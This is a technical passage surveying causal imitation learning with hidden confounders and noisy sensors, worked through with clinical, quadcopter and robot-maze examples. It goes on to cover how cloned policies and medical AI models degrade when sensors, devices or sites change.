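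Wrong sensor figures lead to a wrong rule. If the developer believed lactate was high in 90 percent of hours with illness, when the true figure was 80, the equations would imply that clinicians escalate for 23 percent of patients without illness. The estimated probability of escalation under do(S = low) would rise from 40 to 50 percent, the point at which the target changes. Etesami and Geiger suggest getting the figures from experiments on the sensor or from physics. That is realistic for a camera, but for lactate someone would have to establish how ill a sample of patients was.

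The reading must also have no influence on the action. If clinicians escalated whenever the printed lactate value was high, the solution for y would be −0.17. A share can't be negative, so the mistake would be visible here, but a weaker influence could go unnoticed. CausIL can handle clinicians who look at the reading.

### Too few readings for the hidden context

When a sensor has fewer possible readings than the context has values, there are fewer equations than unknowns. Etesami and Geiger's algorithm then returns the corners of the set of valid solutions, and every weighted average of those corners fits the recorded data equally well.

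The 200 low-pressure hours with three levels of illness are such a case. Lactate is high in 5 percent of the mild hours, 40 percent of the moderate hours and 80 percent of the severe ones. Clinicians escalated moderately in 90 hours, 36 with a high reading and 54 with a low one. At one extreme of the mixes that fit these readings, all 90 hours involve moderate illness, which is the truth. At the other, 48 involve mild illness, 42 severe illness and none moderate illness. More records would not distinguish these mixes, but knowing how many of the 200 hours involved each level of illness would. The 50 aggressive escalations are unambiguous because lactate was high in 40 of them, and a rate of 80 percent is possible only if all 50 hours involved severe illness.

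The missing indicator light is the extreme case, because a car looks the same from above whether its light is on or off. The footage therefore determines only how often drivers brake overall. Etesami and Geiger simulated a version in which the demonstrator sees the other car's speed and light, while the record contains a noisy reading of the demonstrator's own speed. To choose among the policies that fit the record, they added a criterion that restricts speeding up while the light is on and slowing down while it is off. The criterion is based on knowledge about traffic that isn't in the record, so how closely the learned policy matches the demonstrator's depends partly on it.

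They also propose an approximation that avoids solving the equations:

estimated P(a | u) = Σ P(a | W = w) × P(W = w | u), summed over w.

It averages how often the expert takes each action at each reading, over the readings that context u tends to produce. In the two-value example, clinicians escalate in 95 percent of low-pressure hours with a high reading and 34 percent of those with a low one. The resulting estimate is that they escalate for 83 percent of ill patients and 40 percent of the others, when the true figures are 100 and 0. The sensor's noise makes the clinicians' rule look less consistent than it is, though the more frequent action is still correct in both cases.

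Etesami and Geiger prove a limit on the error this blurring causes. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones, is at most I(A; U | W), the information that the true context would add about the action once the reading is known. In the example, the divergence is 0.29 nats and the limit is 0.38. If the reading determines the context, both are zero. The approximation is useless for the indicator light, because if the light is on half the time, the estimated probability of braking is 50 percent whether the light is on or off.

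For linear relationships, the exact correction subtracts the known noise variance from the variance of the reading. In the infusion example, the covariance of action and reading was 4G and the variance of the reading was 5, of which the noise contributed 1, so the corrected estimate is 4G/(5 − 1) = G. Etesami and Geiger tested a version of this on a related task, predicting how one driver's acceleration affects the car behind 1.5 seconds later. They added artificial sensor distortion to real drone recordings of German highways, so they knew the correct answer. With up to 20,000 training examples, the exact method varied more from sample to sample than the averaging method, but it was more accurate once the sample was large enough.

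If the learner's sensor differs from the recorder's, the approximation also requires the probability of each recorder reading given each learner reading. That probability depends on the population as well as the two sensors, so knowing the exact sensor specifications is not enough when the new hospital has sicker patients.

### Earlier states as instruments

Sometimes the disturbance affects the action itself. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. The wind turns the quadcopter, and the record contains its actual heading, not the one the pilot intended. The same wind has already pushed the quadcopter to one side. In the data, quadcopters on the left therefore tend to be turning left, and a clone may learn to turn further left.

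In a simplified version, s is the distance to the left of the intended line and a is the sideways movement in one time step, so sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁. The pilot tries to correct half the distance at each step, and each gust u lasts for two steps:

aₜ = −0.5sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁.

The gusts are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The gust uₜ₋₁ affects both the action aₜ and, through the previous action, the state sₜ. The state sₜ has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with uₜ₋₁, so the clone's coefficient is −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, half the correction the pilot intended. If the clone flies in the same wind, its distance from the line has a variance of 8.

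An instrument is a variable that moves the input but is unrelated to the disturbance. The technique comes from economics, where it goes back at least to a 1928 study of tariffs by Philip Wright. Swamy and colleagues, whose other 2022 paper described latching, use the previous state as the instrument. It must meet three conditions:

- It is unrelated to the disturbance that the current state and action share. The gust uₜ₋₁ began only after the aircraft had reached sₜ₋₁.
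- It helps to predict the current state.
- It affects the action only through the current state.

Predicting the current position from the previous one gives 0.75sₜ₋₁, which doesn't depend on the new gust. Predicting the action from the previous position gives −0.375sₜ₋₁. The action therefore changes by −0.375 when the predicted position changes by 0.75, so the coefficient in the pilot's rule is −0.375/0.75 = −0.5.

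For rules that are not straight lines, the same idea becomes a moment condition, a requirement on averages that the right policy π must satisfy:

E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0.

The policy's errors must average to zero across all moments that follow the same earlier state. The disturbance must add to the intended action and also average to zero. The recovered policy gives the action the pilot would take on average if someone placed the aircraft at s, which is the interventional target for a continuous action.

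Swamy and colleagues give two ways to solve the condition. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone and uses it in a simulator to generate a fresh current state from each earlier state. It then trains a second policy to predict the recorded action from the generated state. The gust in the recorded action did not affect the generated state. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It uses a minimax objective of the same form as CausIL's, and its searching function takes the earlier state as input.

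They tested both methods on a simulated lunar lander and two walking robots, with 10 to 50 demonstrations. Both came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did on all three tasks, and on the walking tasks they nearly matched the expert's reward with enough data.

Comparing the clone with the corrected policy also shows where the disturbance matters. When the aircraft is 4 units to the left, the clone corrects by 1 unit and the corrected policy by 2. The difference of 1 unit is the average strength of the earlier gust when the aircraft is at that position. This comparison is unreliable if the instrument is poor.

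### Why noise in the recorded state is different

Suppose there is no wind, but the position sensor is noisy and the pilot responds to the true position. The sensor's errors then affect neither the flight path nor the pilot's action, so no disturbance affects both the recorded state and the action. The clone's error is the familiar shrinkage toward the average.

The two-stage calculation can undo this shrinkage in a linear system if the errors at different times are independent. In the infusion example, it would return G, which describes the clinicians' rule but is a worse policy than 0.8G if the sensor stays the same.

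When the expert's rule is nonlinear or the decisions are yes-or-no, solving the moment condition with the recorded reading W in place of sₜ generally doesn't recover the expert's rule. The solution resembles CausIL's bridge function, which a developer can't run as a policy on single readings.

CausIL also needs the previous vital signs to reflect the hidden illness, whereas these methods use the previous state as an instrument, which has to be unrelated to the hidden cause. Illness lasts for hours, so the previous vital signs are a bad instrument. In the linear example from the previous section, clinicians responded directly to the vital sign with a strength of 1. If successive vital signs have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, a state-only clone learns 2.7, and using the previous vital sign as an instrument gives 4.2.

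### Longer disturbances and hidden context together

Shao and colleagues allow for a hidden context as well as a disturbance. Their history-based target keeps whatever can be inferred about the context from the history and removes only the disturbance. In the hospital example, illness would be part of the context, so its persistence would not invalidate the method.

The developer must know a number k such that disturbances k steps apart are independent. The moment condition is then

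E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where hₜ is the full history up to now and hₜ₋ₖ the history up to k steps ago. Their algorithm, DML-IL, trains one network to continue a trajectory from hₜ₋ₖ and a second to learn the policy from these generated continuations.

The experiments used 40 training trajectories of 500 steps each, in a simulation of airline pricing and in three tasks in which a simulated robot follows a changing target speed. Only the expert had access to the target speed. In the pricing task, access to the history alone did not help. Clones with and without it both earned about as much as a random policy, and their errors were orders of magnitude larger than DML-IL's. ResiduIL removed the disturbance but had no information about the season or upcoming events, so its reward was well below DML-IL's.

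Shao and colleagues varied k from 1 to 20, and DML-IL's performance fell as k rose. In the pricing task, the hidden context changed about every 30 steps, so a history that ended 20 steps earlier contained little information about it, and DML-IL performed only slightly better than ResiduIL. A distant state is also a weaker instrument. In the quadcopter example, the correlation with the current position is 0.75 one step back, 0.375 two steps back and 0.19 three steps back, and the standard error of the estimated rule roughly doubles with each additional step.

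Choosing k too small is worse, because no amount of data then removes the bias. If each gust lasted three steps instead of two, the clone's coefficient in the quadcopter example would be −0.16. The previous state would no longer be a valid instrument, and using it would give −0.34. Only using states at least two steps back would give the correct −0.5.

Shao and colleagues concede that the true k generally can't be verified. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find a valid instrument from the data. For each earlier state, starting with the most recent, they fit a rule that satisfies the moment condition and calculate the residual, which is the action minus the rule's prediction. If the earlier state is a valid instrument, the residual contains only disturbances that came later, so it should be independent of that state.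 If the instrument is invalid, the average residual is still zero because of the fitting, but the residual's spread or shape may vary with the earlier state. They accept the first state that passes a test of independence from its residual.

In simulations with disturbances lasting three to seven steps and seven kinds of noise, the accuracy of this choice eventually exceeded 80 percent in every configuration and reached 90 percent for the two walking robots. The resulting policies outperformed cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL, especially with few demonstrations.

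Zeng and colleagues prove that the test fails when every relationship is linear and all noise is normally distributed. In that case, zero correlation implies independence, so every candidate passes. If the gusts in the quadcopter example are normally distributed, the test would accept the previous state, which gives the wrong answer of −0.34. Small samples are also risky because the test often misses a real dependence, and the procedure then accepts the candidate.

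Swamy and colleagues list intensive care among their examples, with an unrecorded second condition as the disturbance, but Shao and colleagues say their method does not apply to healthcare because hidden influences there typically do not simply add to the action. That objection seems right for a decision such as whether to escalate. An infusion rate might come closer to meeting the assumption that hidden influences are additive.

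### Choosing inputs from a causal graph

A developer who knows which variables cause which can instead choose which ones the clone gets as input. Tagor and colleagues illustrate this with a small example that uses exact probabilities and is separate from their maze experiments. A robot can take a sheltered route, which succeeds three times in four, or an exposed route, which succeeds only without wind. The expert always takes the route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time. The learner cannot observe which way it is facing but has a compass, which is right in calm weather and wrong in wind.

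The wind blows a quarter of the time in the demonstrations. When the compass points to the sheltered route, the expert takes that route six times in seven. When it points to the exposed route, the expert takes that route three times in five. A clone that picks the expert's most frequent action for each reading therefore follows the compass. The table shows how often each policy succeeds.

| Policy | Wind 25% of the time | Wind 75% of the time |
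|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone that follows the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |
| Clone without the compass, copying the expert's frequencies | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone without the compass, always taking the more frequent route | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The last clone beats the expert after the shift by luck, since the expert's more frequent route happens to be the safe one.

Tagor and colleagues also prove that reweighting the recorded situations can't fix the compass clone. The clone already makes the best prediction of the expert's action for each compass reading, so changing how much each reading counts leaves the policy unchanged.

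Including the compass does harm because orientation and wind both affect its reading. Orientation and wind are unrelated in general, but if the compass points east, either the robot is facing east or the wind has moved the needle, so the two are related among moments with the same reading. Orientation influences the expert's action and wind influences success. Including the compass therefore creates a link between action and success that does not come from the action's effect and that changes with the weather.

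The sequential backdoor criterion, which Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim introduced in 2021, detects such links for a whole series of actions. For each action, the developer proposes a set of recorded inputs and checks the graph as follows:

1. Let every later action depend only on the inputs proposed for it.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the current action.
3. Check whether the current action and the final reward are now unrelated when the proposed inputs are held fixed.

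Once the action's outgoing arrows are removed from the causal graph, the action can't influence the reward, so any remaining association between them must come from a hidden cause. If no association remains, cloning on those inputs reproduces the expert's average reward. An action that has no effect on the reward passes this test automatically.

In the hospital example, no set of inputs satisfies the criterion. Illness influences both the clinicians' decision and the patient's later condition, and neither the vital signs nor the lactate reading fully determines how ill the patient is. Under the criterion, cloning therefore can't be guaranteed to match the clinicians' results, and the criterion doesn't identify a second-best policy.

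The guarantee also does not cover the maze experiments. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that the full condition fails because the robot's orientation is hidden. They drop the compass anyway and argue that position, joint angles and velocities contain enough information to approximate the expert.

Checking the graph over a long episode is slow. It took 4.1 hours for 2,000 time steps, and the list of inputs grew with every step. Tagor and colleagues analyze a short stretch of the graph and reuse the result throughout the episode. They prove this is valid if hidden influences reach back only a fixed number of steps and the graph has the same structure at every step. A slowly developing illness would violate these conditions. They used windows of 10 steps for the ant and 2 for the humanoid.

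### Results in the mazes

Removing the compass does not prevent compounding error. In the medium ant maze, where successful runs take about 300 steps, the clone without the compass reached 88.9 percent of the expert's success rate. In the large maze, where they take about 700 steps, it reached 71.2 percent. The medium humanoid maze has a vibration sensor in place of the compass, and successful runs take more than 1,000 steps. The clone without that sensor reached 30.8 percent. The humanoid also has 21 joints to control, compared with the ant's 8, so episode length is not the only reason for the last drop.

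The two new algorithms use the same restricted inputs but also practice in the environment. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 for every step in the expert's data and 0 for every step of its own, then applies reinforcement learning. Causal IQ-Learn learns action values that make the expert's behavior look optimal. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Expert | Clone with all inputs | Clone with restricted inputs | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
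|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Across the four tasks, Causal SQIL succeeded in an average of 42 percent of attempts and Causal IQ-Learn in 41 percent. The expert averaged 46 percent and the clone with restricted inputs 34 percent. Practice helped most on the medium humanoid maze. An adversarial method with the same restricted inputs succeeded in 74.1 percent of attempts in the medium ant maze, 7.3 percent in the large one and none with the humanoid, so restricting the inputs was not enough for every algorithm.

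Tagor and colleagues describe all four methods without causal adjustment as having zero or near-zero success. That is accurate for the ant, where all four scored 0, but in the large humanoid maze the ordinary clone's 5 percent is close to the expert's 7 percent. The maze results come from only 100 test episodes, with standard errors of two to three percentage points for the clones, so they are too imprecise to distinguish the ordinary clone from the one with restricted inputs.

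The benefit also depends on how badly the wind disturbs the compass. At 15 percent of the standard disturbance in the medium ant maze, three of the four methods that used the compass succeeded in about 80 percent of attempts, close to their counterparts without it, and one did slightly better than its counterpart. The ordinary clone succeeded in only 47.7 percent of attempts with the compass, compared with 80.6 percent without it. Tagor and colleagues suggest that small compass errors led it into unfamiliar states from which it could not recover. At half the standard disturbance, two of the methods that used the compass never succeeded.

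The graph shows that the compass is unsafe, but not how much accuracy the policy loses without it or how large a shift would justify that loss. Anchor regression has a setting for this trade-off. A mistake in the graph, such as a missing arrow from a hidden cause to the action, can also make an unsafe input pass the criterion.

### Comparing the required knowledge

None of these experiments included CausIL, and the methods recover different policies, so a developer can't use the scores to rank them. The developer can at least rule out any method that requires unavailable knowledge.

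| Method | What the developer must know | Policy recovered | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sensors | Error rates of the sensors for every value of the context | The expert's own rule, or a set of possible rules | Wrong error rates, too few distinct readings, experts who act on the reading |
| Earlier states as instruments | How long the disturbance lasts, or enough curvature or non-normal noise to test for it; that it adds to the action | What the expert would do on average if placed in the state | A lasting hidden context such as illness, weak instruments |
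| Earlier history as an instrument | An upper limit on how long the disturbance lasts; that it adds to the action | The expert's rule averaged over the context, given the history | Long disturbances, effects that do not simply add |
| Causal graph | Which variables, recorded or hidden, cause which | A clone restricted to safe inputs, which earns the expert's average reward if the criterion holds | A wrong graph, a hidden cause of both action and outcome |
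| CausIL | That two proxies reflect the context and meet the independence conditions, but not the sensor's error rates | The interventional target | Weak or invalid proxies, a changed population |

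## Moving a cloned policy to another site or sensor

A hospital that wants to install a cloned policy trained elsewhere may not know its sensors' error rates or the causal graph, but it can often find out how it differs from the hospital that supplied the training data. The table shows which policies each difference affects. A difference affects a policy if the same method, given unlimited data from the new hospital, could produce a different policy.

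| What changed | State-only clone | State-and-measurement clone | Interventional target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, P(W given U) | Not affected | Affected | Not affected |
| Dynamics, with the same mix of illness | Affected | Affected | Not affected |
| Hidden-context population, P(U) | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Expert practice, the rule π(s, u) | Affected | Affected | Affected |

The entries for sensor, dynamics and population follow from the analysis by Bo and Ghassami, who assume that the expert's rule never changes. If clinicians in the new hospital follow a different rule, every policy that copies the first hospital's clinicians has the wrong rule for the new one. A change in practice usually comes with a change in dynamics. A new sensor leaves the interventional target unchanged only if clinicians don't act on the printed lactate value.

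### Why tests on the original records miss the bias

Held-out loss depends only on the recorded inputs and actions, and two hospitals that need different policies can produce identical records. In the infusion example, illness has a variance of 4, the sensor adds noise with a variance of 1, and clinicians give G per point of illness. Another hospital with an exact sensor and an illness variance of 5 could produce the same records if its clinicians gave 0.8G per point, with random scatter of variance 0.8G² in their decisions.

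Readings and infusion rates then have the same joint distribution in both hospitals. The clone learns 0.8G in each, with the same held-out error of 0.80G². If both hospitals buy a perfect sensor, the best policy becomes G in the first and stays at 0.8G in the second. A developer could not have determined from the old readings and infusion rates which to expect.

Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, call a random split of a large dataset a weak test because the two parts differ only by chance. Splitting by hospital is more informative. They recommend internal-external cross-validation, which fits the model on all hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. This measures how much performance varies among the hospitals in the dataset, but a new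 analyzer may differ from all the ones those hospitals use.

### Which local data help

The new hospital's own readings are the easiest data to collect, but they don't show whether the analyzer or the patient population is different. Suppose the readings average 1 instead of 0. If the analyzer reads 1 too high, the best response is 0.8G(W − 1). If the patients are sicker by 1 point on average, the best response is 0.8GW + 0.2G. The two responses differ by G for every patient.

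| Local data | What they show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same blood samples on the old and new analyzers | Offset and gain, and noise if the laboratory repeats readings | Changes in patients or practice, and in how lactate relates to illness |
| Local clinicians' actions | How often and in which direction the clone disagrees with them | Which change is responsible |
| A reference measurement of illness for a subsample | The local mix of illness, and the full error between illness and reading | Practice, unless the hospital also records those patients' treatment |

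The reference for illness might be a structured bedside assessment by experienced clinicians. This is expensive, but even modest samples are useful. Fifty pairs of readings from the two analyzers, each with a noise variance of 1, give the offset with a standard error of 0.2. With 100 independent decisions by local clinicians, a disagreement rate of 10 percent has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

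A developer can also estimate how much a move will degrade a model before making it. Luijken and colleagues propose choosing one input that the new setting will measure differently, finding plausible offsets, gains and noise levels in the literature, and simulating their effect on the model. Their example is a diabetes model that they validated with measured body mass index, although clinics might use self-reported height and weight. The model predicted about twice as many cases as occurred in the validation data, and adjusting its baseline risk brought the ratio of observed to expected cases from 0.47 to 1.02. That adjustment required local outcomes, whereas adjusting a cloned policy would require data on local clinicians' actions.

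### Undoing an offset or a gain

Suppose the new sensor reads W′ = 1 + 1.5x + noise. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 1.5 puts the readings back on the old scale, but the 1.5 is easy to misestimate. Regressing the new readings on the old ones gives a slope of 6/5 = 1.2, because noise in the old readings shrinks the slope. If the laboratory runs each sample twice on the old analyzer, the covariance between the two runs is the variance of x, 4. Dividing the covariance between the new and old readings, 6, by 4 gives the correct gain of 1.5.

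Predicting what the old analyzer would have read and giving that prediction to the clone shrinks the response twice. If the new analyzer is as accurate as the old one, the best prediction of the old reading is 0.8W′, and the clone turns it into 0.64GW′. The clone needed no correction in this case, and this one raises its error from 0.80G² to 0.93G².

### Extra noise and a different population

Because no conversion can remove extra noise from a single reading, the policy can only give the reading less weight. If the variance of illness stays at 4, the best response falls from 0.8G to 0.5G when the noise variance rises from 1 to 4. At that higher noise level, the best response would be 0.2G if illness had a variance of 1 in the new population, and 0.75G if it had a variance of 12.

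The developer can estimate the variance of illness without any local actions, by measuring the noise variance from repeated readings and subtracting it from the total variance of the readings (here 8 − 4 = 4). However, running the same blood sample twice measures only the analyzer's noise. The loose relation between lactate and illness affects both runs equally, so the developer needs the reference subsample to measure it.

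A changed mix of patients requires reweighting the probabilities. In the two-value example, 40 percent of patients are ill overall and 70 percent at low pressure, and lactate is high in 80 percent of hours with illness and 10 percent of hours without. If lactate is high in only 24 percent of all hours in the new hospital, the share of ill patients there is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70, or 20 percent. The odds of illness have fallen from 2:3 to 1:4, a factor of 0.375. Multiplying the odds at low pressure by the same factor lowers the probability of illness at low pressure from 70 to 47 percent, and the best state-only policy no longer escalates. This correction is valid only if the analyzer and the link from illness to pressure are unchanged.

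### Making a better sensor worse

With a more precise sensor, the simplest repair is to undo the shrinkage, which turns 0.8G back into G if the new readings are exact. If a hospital cannot alter the policy, for example because a vendor supplies it as a locked neural network, it could instead add noise to the new readings until P(W | U) matches the old sensor's.

In the infusion example, adding noise to exact readings raises the clone's squared error from 0.16G² back up to 0.80G². Adding noise is easier to justify when the clinicians' rule is curved. If they follow a = Gx², the clone learns 0.64GW² + 0.8G. On exact readings it gives 3.36G on average, while clinicians give 4G. Adding the noise back restores the average of 4G, but raises the squared error for individual patients from 4.6G² to 11.5G². This makes sense only if a systematic shortfall is much worse than scattered errors, and refitting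 the clone is better than either option.

Some losses in model performance come from measurement changes that aren't random. In Luijken and colleagues' ovarian cancer data, removing a 50 mm cap on a tumor measurement worsened the model's performance, and a clinic could reapply the cap.

### When to drop the measurement

Dropping the reading is safer when nobody can measure how the new sensor behaves, its errors could be large, and the link between vital signs and illness is unchanged. In the Gaussian example, the state-only clone does better than the unadjusted state-and-measurement clone when the noise variance exceeds about 2.5, compared with 1 in training, or when an offset exceeds about 1.2 standard deviations of illness. If the link between vital signs and illness has changed but the sensor has not, the reading is worth keeping.

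How the hospital drops the reading also affects the old clone's decisions. If it enters the average reading for every patient, the old clone escalates at s ≥ 0.75, whereas a proper state-only clone escalates at s ≥ 0.667. If it instead enters the reading predicted from each patient's vital sign, here s/2, the old clone matches the state-only clone exactly.

### Pooling several hospitals

Training on several hospitals is a safeguard only if the clone can tell them apart. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients, and their sensors have noise variances of 1 and 4. Without hospital labels, the clone learns 4G/6.5 = 0.62G, which is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second. In a third hospital with a perfect sensor, its error would be 0.59G², more than three times that of a clone trained only in the first hospital.

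Sensor offsets also act as noise when readings aren't labeled by sensor. If one of two otherwise identical sensors reads 1 too high and the other 1 too low, pooling their readings adds 1 to the variance, and the clone learns 0.67G instead of 0.8G. With labels, the clone could subtract each sensor's offset.

A hospital label works only for hospitals in the training data. For a new hospital, the policy would need a description of the sensor, such as its offset and noise variance. A label also reflects local treatment habits. If one hospital's clinicians treat more aggressively, the effect the clone learns for their analyzer may include this difference unless the developer has measured the analyzer separately.

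### Mammography machines and glucose monitors

Recent clinical cases involve models that detect or predict disease rather than cloned treatment policies, but their outputs depend on the measuring device in the same way. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 women in the UK. The system recommended further tests for 10.9 percent of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3 percent of those on an older one. These were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap.

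They then ran the system at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. They had set its threshold using data from around 2016, and in 2023 the system flagged 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other. The first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks, the researchers used the new data to raise the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10.0 percent. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the system ranks cases, was 0.98 in both the older data and the live test, so it did not reveal the problem, as with the earlier models that changed instruments.

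Adjusting a threshold until the recall rate looks normal assumes that the patients have not changed. If the women had really been at higher risk, the same adjustment would have hidden it. The human readers' rates are a partial check on whether the patients changed. Kelly and colleagues also report that who attended varied widely from week to week.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared three devices in one Swiss screening program, using 22,673 mammograms and a commercial system that scores each from 0 to 100. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences, the average score was about 10 points lower on the Philips device than on the other two.

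| Device | Flagged, common threshold of 23 | Cancers found | Own threshold | Flagged | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |

With separate thresholds, the model flagged almost a third fewer mammograms and detected two more cancers overall. But it still did poorly on images from the Philips device, as would be expected if those images had lost information or differed from its training images, in addition to shifting the scores. A company executive said that most training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers, and Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used to test them, so the reported improvement is probably somewhat too high.

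Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a device change by simulating it in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*. Their model predicts low blood sugar within the next hour from glucose monitor readings. Adding 20 mg/dL to every reading caused no notable drop in the AUC, but the model missed many more episodes. Adding 5 percent random noise instead caused more false alarms, because noise looks like rapid changes in blood sugar.

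Their measure of how much the inputs had changed was about seven times as large for the 5 percent noise as for the 20 mg/dL offset. A hospital that watches only for unusual inputs could therefore overlook an offset that makes a model miss emergencies. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends also monitoring calibration, missing values and how often staff override the model. It notes that even a new batch of reagent can shift laboratory data.

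### Robots with changed cameras

Robot simulations let researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 policies in *LIBERO-MAX*, most of which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Each of the 8,000 cases has two runs with identical actions until the gripper approaches an object. One run then continues normally, while in the other the researchers change the scene or the camera.

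Every policy did worse after the changes, losing an average of 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points across eight kinds of change. The table shows the losses for four of those kinds.

| Change during the task | Median loss in success (points) | Range over 14 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | 40.7 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
| Camera moves | 29.4 | −0.9 to 55.9 |
| Images become noisy and partly blocked | 27.0 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
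| Lighting changes | 0.6 | −0.7 to 7.6 |

Zhang and colleagues did a separate experiment that is closer to installing a policy at a new site. They ran 1,000 cases for three policies with the changed camera in place from the start.

| Policy | Original camera | Changed from the start | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

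HiMem-WAM lost only 3.7 points with the new view, so the view clearly contained enough information for the tasks. X-VLA's collapse therefore comes from how that policy handles the images.

The researchers tried filling in blocked areas and removing noise from images before passing them to X-VLA. In 300 cases, its success rate on noisy images rose from 40.7 to 47.7 percent, compared with about 67 percent without noise. This kind of repair isn't possible for a single lactate reading with extra noise, because it has no equivalent of the neighboring pixels that help reconstruct damaged ones.

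### Measuring the change before acting

A robot can sometimes collect its own calibration data. In *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) study changes in how an arm carries out commands, caused, for example, by a stiffer controller, a delay or a heavy load. The first camera image looks the same in all these cases. Training on varied dynamics does not solve this, and they report that a policy trained this way did worse than the original on changes absent from training. This is the pooling problem again, because the policy cannot distinguish one arm from another.

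The method, PEA, makes the arm perform 30 short test movements before each task. It pushes along one axis at a time, twice forward and twice back. The size of the response gives the gain, and its timing gives the delay. Because the commands cancel out, any net displacement reveals an outside force. If the arm moves 1.6 times as far as it should, PEA divides later commands by 1.6. It also adds a constant to the commands to counter a steady force. These are the same corrections as for a sensor's gain and offset, applied to the policy's output.

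On one set of simulated tasks with changed stiffness, loads and delays, this method raised Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 61.0 to 89.7 percent without retraining. A version that estimated only the gain lowered it to 38.0 percent. With delays of one or two steps, the uncorrected policy still succeeded in 98 and 92 percent of attempts, but the gain-only version treated the delays as changes in gain and never succeeded, so correcting for the wrong kind of change can be much worse than not correcting at all. Even the full method lowered success from 79 to 62 percent on another set of tasks with a softer controller, because its model describes stiffness only approximately.

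There is little evidence from real hardware. On a real arm carrying a 200-gram load, another policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts without PEA and 8 of 10 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues trained a small add-on network on examples with varied cameras to handle camera changes. When camera and gain changed together, the add-on raised success from 76.3 to 93.0 percent. An add-on that used no information from the test movements reached 90.8 percent, about the same. Training on varied cameras works here because the image shows where the camera is.

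### Unfamiliar inputs and persistent bias

X-VLA's failure and the clone's 0.8G rule need different remedies. An unfamiliar camera view is a gap in the training data, which examples from more cameras can fill. The 0.8G rule is wrong for a new sensor even when every reading is familiar. When the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, 88 percent of readings still fall in the range that contained 95 percent of the old ones. With a perfect sensor, 97 percent do, so an alarm for unusual inputs would rarely sound in either case.

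Alarms based on a robot's behavior have a similar blind spot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that detect inconsistent actions or a lack of progress in the task. A check for inconsistency would miss a clone that gives every patient 20 percent too little, because the error is the same each time.

A hospital can separate the two problems by checking the clone on local patients who closely resemble many patients in the training data. If the clone disagrees with local clinicians mainly about other patients, more varied training data should help. If it also errs in the same direction for these similar patients, the likely causes are the four listed in the table of changes, and paired readings are an easy way to check the sensor first.
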